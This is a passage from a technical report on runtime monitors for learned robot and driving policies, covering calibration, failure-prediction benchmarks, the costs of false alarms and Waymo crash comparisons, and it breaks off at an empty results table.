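The share of errors missed depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and it could be much higher in service. Suppose 1% of a robot's inputs show new kinds of object, and the network gets all of these wrong, along with 7% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it would make 100 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 693 on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the errors on unfamiliar inputs, which are 13% of the total.

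Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed when they counted errors caught instead of unfamiliar images caught. A developer who chooses a monitor by how well it catches unfamiliar images may therefore get one that is worse at catching errors. They improved one monitor by limiting its examples of normal data to images that the network classifies correctly. This raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with little change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

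### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared monitors for unfamiliar inputs and for model errors, and added one for the operational design domain (ODD). The network they monitored finds the runway in images from an aircraft about to land. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It failed their strict standard for locating the runway on 20% of the test images.

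- The ODD monitor used the aircraft's position and orientation, which would come from other instruments in flight. It rejected an image if the aircraft was outside a set approach path, for example more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or rolled by more than 10 degrees.
- The OOD monitor measured the brightness, colour saturation, randomness and edges of each image, and rejected images with extreme values.
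- The model-error monitor recorded the range of the network's internal features during correct detections, and rejected images whose features fell outside it.

The table converts the published results into detection and false-alarm rates for single images.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 20% |
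| OOD | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Model-error | 20% | 8% | 18% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 18% |

A monitor that rejected 20% of the images at random would reject about 20% of both the errors and the correct answers. The ODD and OOD monitors did little better than this random baseline. The model-error monitor caught about as many errors as the OOD monitor with fewer than half the false alarms, which supports the argument for targeting errors directly.

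Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they caught far more errors than any one alone. However, three independent random alarms with the same rejection rates would also have caught more than 40% of the errors. The ODD monitor may still be worth having, since a correct answer outside the ODD could be luck and the safety evidence doesn't apply there.

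The OOD monitor was more useful when the researchers added noise, fog, blur or extra brightness to the images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of those errors, while the model-error monitor caught only 6%. But the OOD monitor also rejected nearly every image with slight noise, although the network was right on 68% of them. Under a medium blur that resembles frosted glass, it caught only about one error in six. Dario and colleagues deliberately used a simple OOD monitor, and they say monitors like these still reject too many correct answers for safety-critical systems.

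### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold that limits one kind of mistake, such as false alarms, without assuming anything about the shape of the scores' distribution. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 successful runs and want the monitor to raise an alarm on at most 5% of successful runs. They take the highest score from each recorded run, because one high score is enough to trigger an alarm, and set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these 99 values.

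If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 values. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5 in 100. In general, with $N$ runs and a target of $\epsilon$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest value, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and a 5% target, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the highest value recorded. With fewer runs, $k$ is larger than $N$, and the method can't provide a usable threshold at all.

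Engineers calibrate alarm thresholds on whole runs because scores from neighbouring moments in the same run are related. Agia does this for robot arms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls it simple but conservative to use each run's highest score.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not the detection rate. A monitor that produced random scores would meet the same 5% limit and miss about 95% of failures.

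The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have recorded. With any one set, the long-run false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee that also limits the chance that the calibration set is misleading. With 99 independent runs, engineers who want to be 95% confident that their monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5% should use the 98th smallest value instead of the 95th. The higher threshold will usually miss more failures.

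### When deployment differs from calibration

The ranking argument requires the new run and the recorded runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. This may not hold once a robot is in service. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, a changed environment and changes in operator behavior as possible causes. A software update can also violate exchangeability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a new control policy may change future scores and invalidate the guarantee.

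Suppose a warehouse replaces its lamps, and the new light raises the scores enough that a quarter of successful runs exceed the old threshold. The false-alarm rate is then 25%, up from the 5% recorded at calibration. If the new light lowers the scores instead, false alarms will fall, but the monitor may miss more failures.

Engineers can allow for a moderate change in conditions by widening the limits, as in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026). That method keeps the guarantee if the new conditions differ from the old by no more than a stated amount, which engineers have to estimate.

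Detecting that conditions have changed doesn't show how much harm the change has done. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a change in all eight, but the size of the change barely correlated (at most 0.19) with how far the conformal guarantee had deteriorated. These were not robot tasks, but a fleet operator who relies on similar tests could have the same problem. Counting false alarms in service is a more direct check, but it requires someone to judge whether each interrupted run would have succeeded.

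### A flight-test monitor calibrated on failures

Engineers can limit missed alarms by calibrating on failures instead of successes. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, did this for pilots testing aircraft whose exact behaviour is still unknown. In their simulation, the pilot pushes the rudder fully one way and then the other, for a second each. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity.

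The monitor takes the last three sensor readings, predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and compares the prediction with stored examples from safe and unsafe flights. The score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger. Feldman and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 50 unsafe flights. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the monitor alerts the pilot when the score is at or below the 46th smallest calibration score.

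They repeated the calibration with 10 different sets of flights and tested on 500 more. The miss rate stayed within its target, and the monitor rarely disturbed safe flights. It outperformed every alternative except a simpler score based on the predicted sideways acceleration, which is available only when engineers can write the safety limit as a formula.

A quarter of a second barely gives a pilot time to begin reacting. The guarantee also applies only to aircraft drawn from the same range of simulated behaviour, so it would not cover a real aircraft outside that range. Collecting 50 unsafe flights is easy in simulation but would be dangerous with real aircraft.

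### Thresholds for unknown threats

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether engineers can set a good threshold without knowing what will go wrong. They used 24 image monitors and nine threats, again consisting of new objects, altered images and attacks. For each threat, they chose the threshold using four different collections of images:

- familiar images only
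- familiar images and examples of the threat itself
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats.

The thresholds worked best when engineers set them using familiar images and examples of the threat itself. Adding examples of the other eight threats removed this advantage, probably because they diluted the relevant ones. For an unknown threat, Dang and colleagues recommend using familiar images alone. They also point out that knowing the threat in advance is unrealistic, since developers who had examples of it would normally train the network on them. Published results may therefore be too optimistic when researchers tune and test a monitor on the same threat.

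The way engineers balance missed errors against false alarms also matters. One common measure of performance, the F1 score, led to a threshold that rejected every image in 116 of 864 experiments. Dang and colleagues got more balanced results by maximising

$$\sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Compared with the usual practice of accepting 95% of correct answers, this caught more errors but raised more false alarms. A 5% conformal target is close to the usual practice, so it may also be the wrong choice for a robot whose failures are much more costly than its interruptions.

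### Connecting the alarm to a safe response

An alarm is useful only if the robot can still respond safely. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a delivery drone that uses a camera to avoid obstacles and lands if the camera's software becomes unreliable. Landing is dangerous if the drone is above a busy road.

The controller repeatedly makes two plans that begin with the same move. One continues the task, and the other uses only measurements that don't depend on the network to bring the robot to a place where it can stay safe. In a simulated road crossing, the drone kept a landing spot on the near side within reach and slowed down until it could plan a safe landing on the far side. The monitor must raise an alarm before the network's position error exceeds what the controller can tolerate, so that the escape plan is still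 valid.

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on runs where the network's error became too large. If $m$ calibration runs contain such an error and $\delta$ is the chosen risk, the probability of missing one in service is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{m+1} + D$$

Here $D$ measures how much the conditions at the moment of error differ between calibration and service, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. With $m$ at 49 and $\delta$ at 3%, the limit is 5% when $D$ is 0 and 25% when $D$ is 0.2. Sinha and colleagues note that $D$ is impossible to bound tightly without further assumptions.

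Researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi along a runway. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the aircraft then met rain, snow and darkness. The monitor used a second network that compresses and reconstructs each image, because a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. After 100 calibration runs, they carried out 900 test runs. With a 10% risk limit, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

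In the remaining stopped runs, the aircraft would have stayed on the runway without help. The monitor had almost no false alarms by the researchers' definition, because the network's error was too large in nearly every run the monitor stopped. But a large error doesn't always cause an accident, so even a monitor that detects errors perfectly will sometimes stop a robot unnecessarily.

The calibration runs included the same kinds of weather as the test runs, so the weather was new to the driving network but not to the people who set the threshold. This is the favourable case in Dang and colleagues' experiments. The method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a brief fault ends the task.

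### Monitors that share a sensor with the controller

An attacker who deceives the controller's sensor can also deceive a monitor that reads the same sensor. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested this in simulations of OpenPilot, software that steers a car and controls its speed. They imitated a printed pattern on the vehicle ahead that makes the camera software misjudge how far away that vehicle is. They tried automatic emergency braking with the deceived software's data and with data from an independent source, and concluded that independent sensors are critical for emergency braking.

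An unfamiliarity score offers little protection against an attacker who knows how it works. In image tests in *TriScore* (2026), 86% to 99% of such an attacker's inputs were misclassified and went undetected. Runtime assurance has a similar weakness, since most research on it assumes that nobody is manipulating the sensors, according to *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025).

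*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that adding sensors of the same type helps against random interference but not against an attack designed for that type. A mixture of cameras, radar and lidar is harder to deceive, but these sensors can still fail together without an attacker. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software can delay or corrupt sensor data before the car combines it, and that alignment errors can shift the apparent position of objects while each sensor still seems to work normally.

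## Experiments on predicting when a learned robot policy will fail

A camera image can look ordinary while a robot arm is failing. Researchers have therefore built monitors that follow a whole rollout and use information from the policy as well as from the camera. Many score well in published comparisons, but experiments from late 2026 suggest that some monitors score higher by waiting. The experiments also suggest that acting on an accurate alarm can do more harm than ignoring it.

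### What the monitors measure

Sentinel is the pair of monitors that Agia tested on a chair-pushing robot, one measuring the disagreement between successive chunks and the other using GPT-4o to judge progress from video. Many policies generate movements partly at random, so the same image can produce several different chunks. The disagreement monitor, called STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), therefore draws a batch of possible chunks at each step and compares it with the previous batch over the moments that both cover. It then adds up the differences:

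$$S_t = \sum_{s \le t} D(P_{s-1}, P_s)$$

Here $P_s$ is the batch at step $s$, and $D$ measures how far apart two batches are. The alarm threshold is a total that 95% of successful calibration runs finished without exceeding.

FAIL-Detect and FIPER detect departures from successful runs, so they need no examples of failure for training. FAIL-Detect's score, logpZO, comes from a network trained to turn random noise into observations from successful runs. Running the network backwards turns a new observation into noise, and an unlikely noise value suggests that the observation differs from those in successful runs.

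FIPER combines two scores, one for how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and one for how uncertain the policy is about what to do. The unfamiliarity score comes from random network distillation (RND), in which engineers train one network to imitate the output of another, which has fixed random weights, on successful runs. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar observations, so its error serves as the score. FIPER measures uncertainty by how widely the policy's possible action chunks are spread. It raises an alarm only when both scores are high. A new mug in the background might raise the unfamiliarity score, but it would not trigger an alarm if the policy still proposed much the same grasp every time.

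SAFE predicts failure from the policy's internal activations. For OpenVLA, it averages the activations that produce the next action into a list of 4,096 numbers. A small network, trained on successful and failed rollouts, converts the list into one failure score. SAFE requires access to the policy's internals, and engineers may have to retrain the monitor whenever they retrain the policy.

All of these methods rely mostly on evidence about the present. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, point out that a scene can look normal when the next action is about to ruin it. Their monitor therefore also predicts the consequences of that action. ReAP has two parts:

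- The detector takes the current camera images and outputs a risk between 0 and 1. In training, every image from a successful run has the label 0, while the labels in a failed run climb steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
- The predictor takes the current images and the movements that the policy proposes, usually the next ten. It predicts how the detector would represent the scene after those movements, and the detector's final stage converts the prediction into a future risk.

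ReAP raises an alarm if either the detector's risk or the predictor's risk passes its threshold. In one simulated run, the gripper rotated too far during a grasp. The detector's risk stayed below its threshold, but the predictor raised an alarm.

### ReAP's comparison with other monitors

Liu and colleagues used two main scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that always does. Time-weighted accuracy gives less credit for a late alarm:

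$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{caught}}\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T_i}\right) + \text{share of successes without an alarm}\right]$$

Here $N_F$ is the number of failed runs, $t_i$ is the time of the first alarm in run $i$, and $T_i$ is the length of that run. A monitor that first raises an alarm halfway through every failed run, and raises no false alarms, has a balanced accuracy of 1 and a time-weighted accuracy of 0.75.

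The table compares ReAP with the best competing method on each metric. The simulated tasks come from two public collections, LIBERO and RoboTwin, and the physical tasks used a robot with two arms and three cameras.

| Policy and task | Time-weighted: ReAP | Time-weighted: best rival | Balanced: ReAP | Balanced: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.701 | 0.622 (SAFE) | 0.770 | 0.808 (FIPER) |
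| π0, simulated | 0.780 | 0.758 (SAFE) | 0.865 | 0.874 (RND) |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.701 | 0.667 (RND) | 0.785 | 0.815 (FIPER) |
| Fast-WAM, simulated | 0.651 | 0.578 (SAFE) | 0.779 | 0.636 (SAFE) |
| π0.5, folding cloth | 0.603 | 0.624 (SAFE) | 0.713 | 0.688 (SAFE) |
| π0.5, stacking plates | 0.818 | 0.801 (SAFE) | 0.900 | 0.893 (logpZO) |
| π0.5, picking up cubes | 0.718 | 0.668 (FIPER) | 0.800 | 0.800 (FIPER) |

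ReAP has the best time-weighted accuracy in all four simulated settings, but another method has better balanced accuracy in three of them. On the physical robot, SAFE has better time-weighted accuracy than ReAP for folding cloth. The physical tests had only 40 attempts per task, and about 10 of the plate-stacking attempts failed. Catching one more of those failures would raise balanced accuracy by about 0.05, far more than the 0.007 gap between ReAP and the closest competing method.

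ReAP's main advantage is earlier warning. Liu and colleagues had a language model mark roughly when each failed LIBERO run began to go wrong. With OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came an average of 8% of the run's length before that point, while FIPER's came 49% after it. STAC's alarms were also early with π0, but it raised so many false alarms that its balanced accuracy was only 0.578.

The way Liu and colleagues trained SAFE also affected the comparison. They gave it the same steadily rising labels as ReAP, instead of labeling every moment of a failed run as 1. This raised SAFE's time-weighted accuracy with OpenVLA from 0.498 to 0.622, but lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.797 to 0.687. With the simpler labels, SAFE would also have beaten ReAP on balanced accuracy.

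When Liu and colleagues replaced the proposed movements with movements from another run of the same task, the predictor's time-weighted accuracy fell from 0.683 to 0.618, which is good evidence that it uses the proposed movements. The predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π0.5 needs to compute a chunk. STAC and FIPER took about 224 milliseconds, including the policy's own computation, because they generate many possible chunks.

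A fleet operator also needs to know whether a monitor will still work after the policy changes. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on runs by one policy and tested it on another. When trained on OpenVLA and tested on π0, it had a time-weighted accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.780 for a version trained on π0. When trained on π0 and tested on OpenVLA, it scored 0.629, compared with 0.701 for a version trained on OpenVLA. ReAP did worse on three tasks left out of training, scoring 0.568. The next best monitor scored 0.556. Both scores are not far above the 0.5 that a monitor would get by never raising an alarm, and they may be too high because the thresholds were set using runs of the new tasks.

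### Named features on a physical robot

The sparse-feature monitor of Ahmed and colleagues uses features that match plain facts, such as "gripper near the bowl". It records whether each named feature is active now, how much of the recent past it was active, and how often it has switched on and off. The failure score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so engineers can see how much each named feature contributed, whereas SAFE's score does not explain what is going wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when the score stays above the threshold for three frames in a row.

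In simulation with π0.5, the monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successes. Ahmed and colleagues then tried it on a physical arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The arm failed in 11 of 19 attempts, always at the lid step. The monitor caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in the 8 successes. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot.

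These counts are compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 39% to 94% and a false-alarm rate from under 1% to 53%. They also come from the best of several versions of the monitor. The team fixed all the versions in advance, but picking the best one afterwards still favours a lucky result. For the main version, a randomly chosen failure had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen success, with a 95% interval of 44% to 95%. That interval includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the main version may have been no better than chance.

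Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short recordings of each failure. The operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with about 65% in simulation with OpenVLA. Operators who stop robots promptly, as they should, will therefore collect less failure data for training a monitor.

On another task, stacking cups, the monitor caught 8 of 14 failures with one false alarm. It caught all six attempts that failed at the second cup but none of the four that failed at the first. Those four ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise. The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. A language model wrote diagnoses from the features, but it correctly identified only 3 of the 8 stove failures that the team could check.

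### Replacing the detector with a clock

Suppose a robot takes 20 to 30 seconds to complete a task, and each run ends on success or at a 60-second limit. A monitor with no sensors could raise an alarm on any run still going at 31 seconds and catch every failure with no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be perfect, but it could not predict at 15 seconds which runs would fail.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested how much this affects published results. They replaced the detector with a clock and left the rest of each evaluation alone, including the calibration and scoring. If the clock raises an alarm after $q$ steps, it does so on exactly the runs that last longer than $q$. The best balanced accuracy that any clock can reach is therefore

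$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \max_q\left[F_S(q) - F_F(q)\right]\right)$$

where $F_S(q)$ is the share of successful runs that have ended by step $q$ and $F_F(q)$ is the share of failed runs that have. If all successes but no failures have ended by some step, the limit is 1. If both kinds of run always last equally long, it is 0.5. Anyone with a list of run lengths and outcomes can calculate this limit without running a monitor. Li and colleagues did so for 25 published sets of rollouts, and it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them.

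They then compared a calibrated clock with FIPER on FIPER's own five tasks.

| Task | Balanced: FIPER | Balanced: clock | Time-weighted: FIPER | Time-weighted: clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |

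The clock's largest advantage was on PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place and every failed run lasted to the 38-step limit. FIPER and the clock both detected nearly every failure, but FIPER raised false alarms on 56% of successful runs and the clock on 6%. The clock did badly on Stacking because it never raised an alarm with the threshold set from calibration runs. With the best possible threshold, it would have scored 0.99.

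Time-weighted accuracy passed this check. The clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER on it, because a clock's alarm has to come after most successful runs are over. On PushT, the published figures imply that the clock's alarms came about nine-tenths of the way through a failed run and FIPER's about a third of the way through. The protection is still incomplete, since an alarm at the best possible fixed moment would score slightly higher than FIPER on both PushT (0.570) and Stacking (0.646).

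Elapsed time is thus a weaker explanation for ReAP's lead in time-weighted accuracy than it would be for a lead in balanced accuracy. The experiment with swapped movements also supports ReAP, since swapping movements would not affect a clock, meaning a predictor that uses only elapsed time. But Liu and colleagues did not compare ReAP with a clock. In the rollouts that SAFE's developers published for the same LIBERO tasks, every failure ran to the time limit and no success did, so a clock could reach a balanced accuracy of 1.

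The check also changes how to read Agia's results with the chair-pushing robot. GPT-4o's results give a balanced accuracy of 0.95. Successful attempts took 12 to 24 steps and failed ones 40 to 84, so a clock calibrated by Sentinel's own rule caught all 10 failures with two false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 0.90. With only 20 attempts, the difference between GPT-4o and the clock could easily be chance. STAC scored between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on how it measured the disagreement. Its output also depends on elapsed time, because its running total can only grow during a run.

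#### Changing only the stopping rule

Li and colleagues confirmed the explanation with the robot policy GR00T N1.7, following a plan they had fixed in advance. They collected 816 new simulated runs, of which 316 succeeded. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when they scored every run over the same fixed length, and 0.965 when they scored the same runs but ended each successful one at the moment the robot succeeded.

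They acknowledge that the design nearly guaranteed this result. Every failure ran to the time limit, and the clock's threshold came from the lengths of successful runs, so the main unknown was whether successful runs would end before the limit. The experiment does show that a stopping rule can produce a near-perfect score on its own.

A fairer test compares only runs still in progress at a given moment, so that a score based only on elapsed time is the same for all of them. A quarter of the way through the longest run, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.601 on Stacking and 0.547 on Sorting. Both are better than chance but far below its scores over full runs. On PushT, FIPER was not clearly better than chance at any moment Li and colleagues examined.

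In another test with GR00T, the researchers measured how much camera images add to what a monitor can learn from the robot's joint positions and movements. Over 1,248 rollouts of two tasks, adding a score for unfamiliar images improved the monitor's ranking of failures above successes by 0.0035, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. They had set 0.02 as the smallest improvement that would matter in practice. The image score was simple, so a monitor such as ReAP might gain more from the camera.

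Ahmed and colleagues also compared their named-feature monitor with a timing rule that raised an alarm once a run had lasted longer than 95% of successful runs. In simulation, the timing rule raised its alarm 49 to 158 steps after the failure began. The monitor took 10 to 28 steps, so it was detecting more than how long a run had lasted.

A monitor can still legitimately use elapsed time, and a timeout is easy to implement, so every robot should probably have one. If a task normally takes 30 seconds, a robot still working on it after a minute needs attention. But a timeout can't prevent failures that happen before it triggers, such as a spill ten seconds into the task.

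### Whether a failing robot can still be saved

Even a genuine early warning is useful only if something can be done about the failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this in the simulation study RESCUE. They saved the state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps during 1,562 rollouts, 262 of which failed, and ran 128,340 continuations, called branches, from those points. In some branches the policy continued without intervention. In others the robot first followed a fixed recovery script, pausing, lowering and releasing whatever it was holding, and backing away before the policy resumed. Each branch had only the time left in the original 220-step attempt.

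Most branches included small random changes to the arm's movements, because an exact replay would usually fail in the same way. The team ran at least four branches for each option at each saved state, and up to 16 when the result was close. They called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. To check the method, they replayed 3,000 saved states without an intervention, and every replay matched the original joint movements exactly.

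The table shows how many failed runs contained at least one recoverable state. In the settings with varied scenes, the researchers changed features such as the camera view and the layout. In the other settings, they made the policy worse by adding noise to the robot's movements.

| Policy and setting | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
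| π0.5, varied scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The recovery script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures for OpenVLA-OFT in varied scenes, made no difference for π0.5, and did harm when the failures came from noise. A likely reason for the harm is that noisy failures are often due to chance, so another try may well succeed, while the script uses up 20 to 30 steps and may put down an object the robot was holding correctly. An operator therefore can't assume that a recovery routine that helps one version of a policy will help the next.

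Recovery also has to start early. In the 33 runs that the script could save, the last recoverable state was at a median of step 64 of 220. A monitor that counts the time since the gripper last moved noticeably raised its alarms on failed runs at step 133 on average. An alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, so much of the lateness reflects how early recovery becomes impossible.

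### The break-even false-alarm rate

The alternative to saving an attempt is to stop it, reset the scene and start over. This saves the time that a doomed attempt would have wasted, but each false alarm throws away an attempt that would have succeeded. Suppose a share $p$ of attempts fail, the monitor catches a share $d$ of the failures, each detection saves $s$ and each false alarm costs $l$. Acting on the alarms pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

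$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d\,s}{l}$$

If a robot fails in 10% of attempts and a monitor catches 80% of the failures, the monitor will catch 80 of the 100 failures in 1,000 attempts. If each detection saves 0.5 cost units and each false alarm adds 2, those detections save 40 units, and 20 false alarms would cancel the savings. Since there are 900 successful attempts, the monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 20 in 900, or about 2.2%. At a rate of 5%, it would raise 45 false alarms, which would add 90 units and leave a net loss of 50.

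Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the saving and the loss from the length of the runs:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + c\,(t_{\text{fa}} - T_s) + C}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one step, $T_f$ is the length of a failed run and $t_d$ is the step at which the monitor detects the failure. In the denominator, 1 is the cost of a reset and $C$ is the expected cost of completing the task after the reset. The middle term is negative because a false alarm at step $t_{\text{fa}}$ saves the remaining steps of a run that would have ended at step $T_s$. The researchers set the cost of a typical successful run to a tenth of the cost of a reset.

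When the monitor that counts time since the last movement was run on OpenVLA-OFT in varied scenes, each detection saved about 0.09 resets and each false alarm added about 1.24. The policy failed 13.7% of the time and the monitor caught 88% of the failures, so the monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

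The researchers set the thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation runs, but the rates were higher on new runs, averaging 26.5% for their version of SAFE with OpenVLA-OFT. The conformal calibration described earlier can limit false alarms only while new runs resemble the old ones. Even a threshold that gave exactly 5% would have been too permissive here.

None of the monitors the team tested was clearly better than doing nothing in either of the varied-scene settings. Using the recovery script instead of a full reset cut the losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no clear benefit. When the team chose thresholds to minimise losses directly, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on the test runs. Yet the same monitors had scored well on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons.

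Whether a monitor reduces costs depends heavily on how often the policy fails. The team's version of SAFE did reduce costs with a deliberately weakened policy that failed 34% of the time. In the example with 10% failures, an update that cut the failure rate to 1% would lower the break-even rate from 2.2% to 0.2%. A monitor that reduces costs with an unreliable policy can therefore raise them once the policy improves.

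The same calculation applies to ReAP. At one threshold setting, ReAP caught 62 of 75 OpenVLA failures but raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successes (28%). OpenVLA failed on 46% of attempts, so with the illustrative costs of 0.5 and 2, the break-even false-alarm rate is about 18%, and resetting on every alarm would lose money. With π0, which failed on 20% of attempts, the same setting caught 51 of 60 failures and raised false alarms on 3 of 90 successes (3.3%). The break-even rate for π0 is about 5%, so the monitor would probably be worth using, although 3 false alarms in 90 successes is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%.

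#### Limits of the simulation and the cost model

All of RESCUE's results come from simulation, and all 262 failures were runs that reached the time limit. The results do not include the harm from a broken glass, a damaged gripper or an injured person. If each detection in the 10% example saved 20 units instead of 0.5, the break-even rate would be 89%, provided the alarm came in time and stopping was safe.

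The cost figures are also assumptions. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the cost of a successful run from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and acting on the movement monitor's alarms still produced a net loss with OpenVLA-OFT in varied scenes. However, the result could differ between a warehouse where a reset takes two seconds and one where a technician has to walk over. The team calculated the effect of resetting but did not simulate it. The calculation treats each new attempt as a fresh draw from the same mix of tasks, but a real robot may face the same awkward object again after a reset. The study also covered only two policies and one recovery script, and the varied scenes came from ten basic tasks.

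An operator can put its own costs into the formula and get the failure rate and run length from ordinary logs. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure once alarms interrupt the robot. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem on their physical robot by recording ReAP's alarms without acting on them. An operator could do the same for a trial period after each update, on tasks where a failure would do no harm.

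## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

Detection and false-alarm rates measure how well a monitor works, not whether a fleet hurts fewer people than human drivers would have. Driverless cars have now covered enough miles to answer part of that question. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from the 220.6 million that Waymo reported for the end of March.

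Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers requires only the number of crashes and miles driven for each. Most of the difficulty lies in making sure both crash counts include the same kinds of events under the same conditions.

### Choosing a human benchmark

Waymo's method comes from a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Kusano and colleagues took the fleet's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from state police records. They matched the two sets by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's current figures therefore compare its cars with passenger vehicles in the same counties and leave out freeways.

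Crash rates also vary within a county, so matching by county is not enough. Suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles in a city's dense centre and 2 in its suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their overall rate is 3.2. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 6.2. Waymo adjusts for this by dividing each city into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

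Crash rates for fleets and human drivers must also use the same unit. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's crash count covers only its own vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look more than 70% worse than it is.

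NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one. Waymo raises its human-driver benchmark for injury crashes accordingly. It doesn't adjust its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries because it has no estimate of how many go unreported, so those benchmarks are probably a little too low.

Analysts also have to choose how severe a crash must be to count. Minor crashes provide plenty of data, but human drivers often don't report them, while driverless fleets usually have to. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Serious injuries are easier to compare fairly, but there are very few of them.

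### Waymo's results through June 2026

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentage reductions and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated with the standard Poisson method for rare events, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
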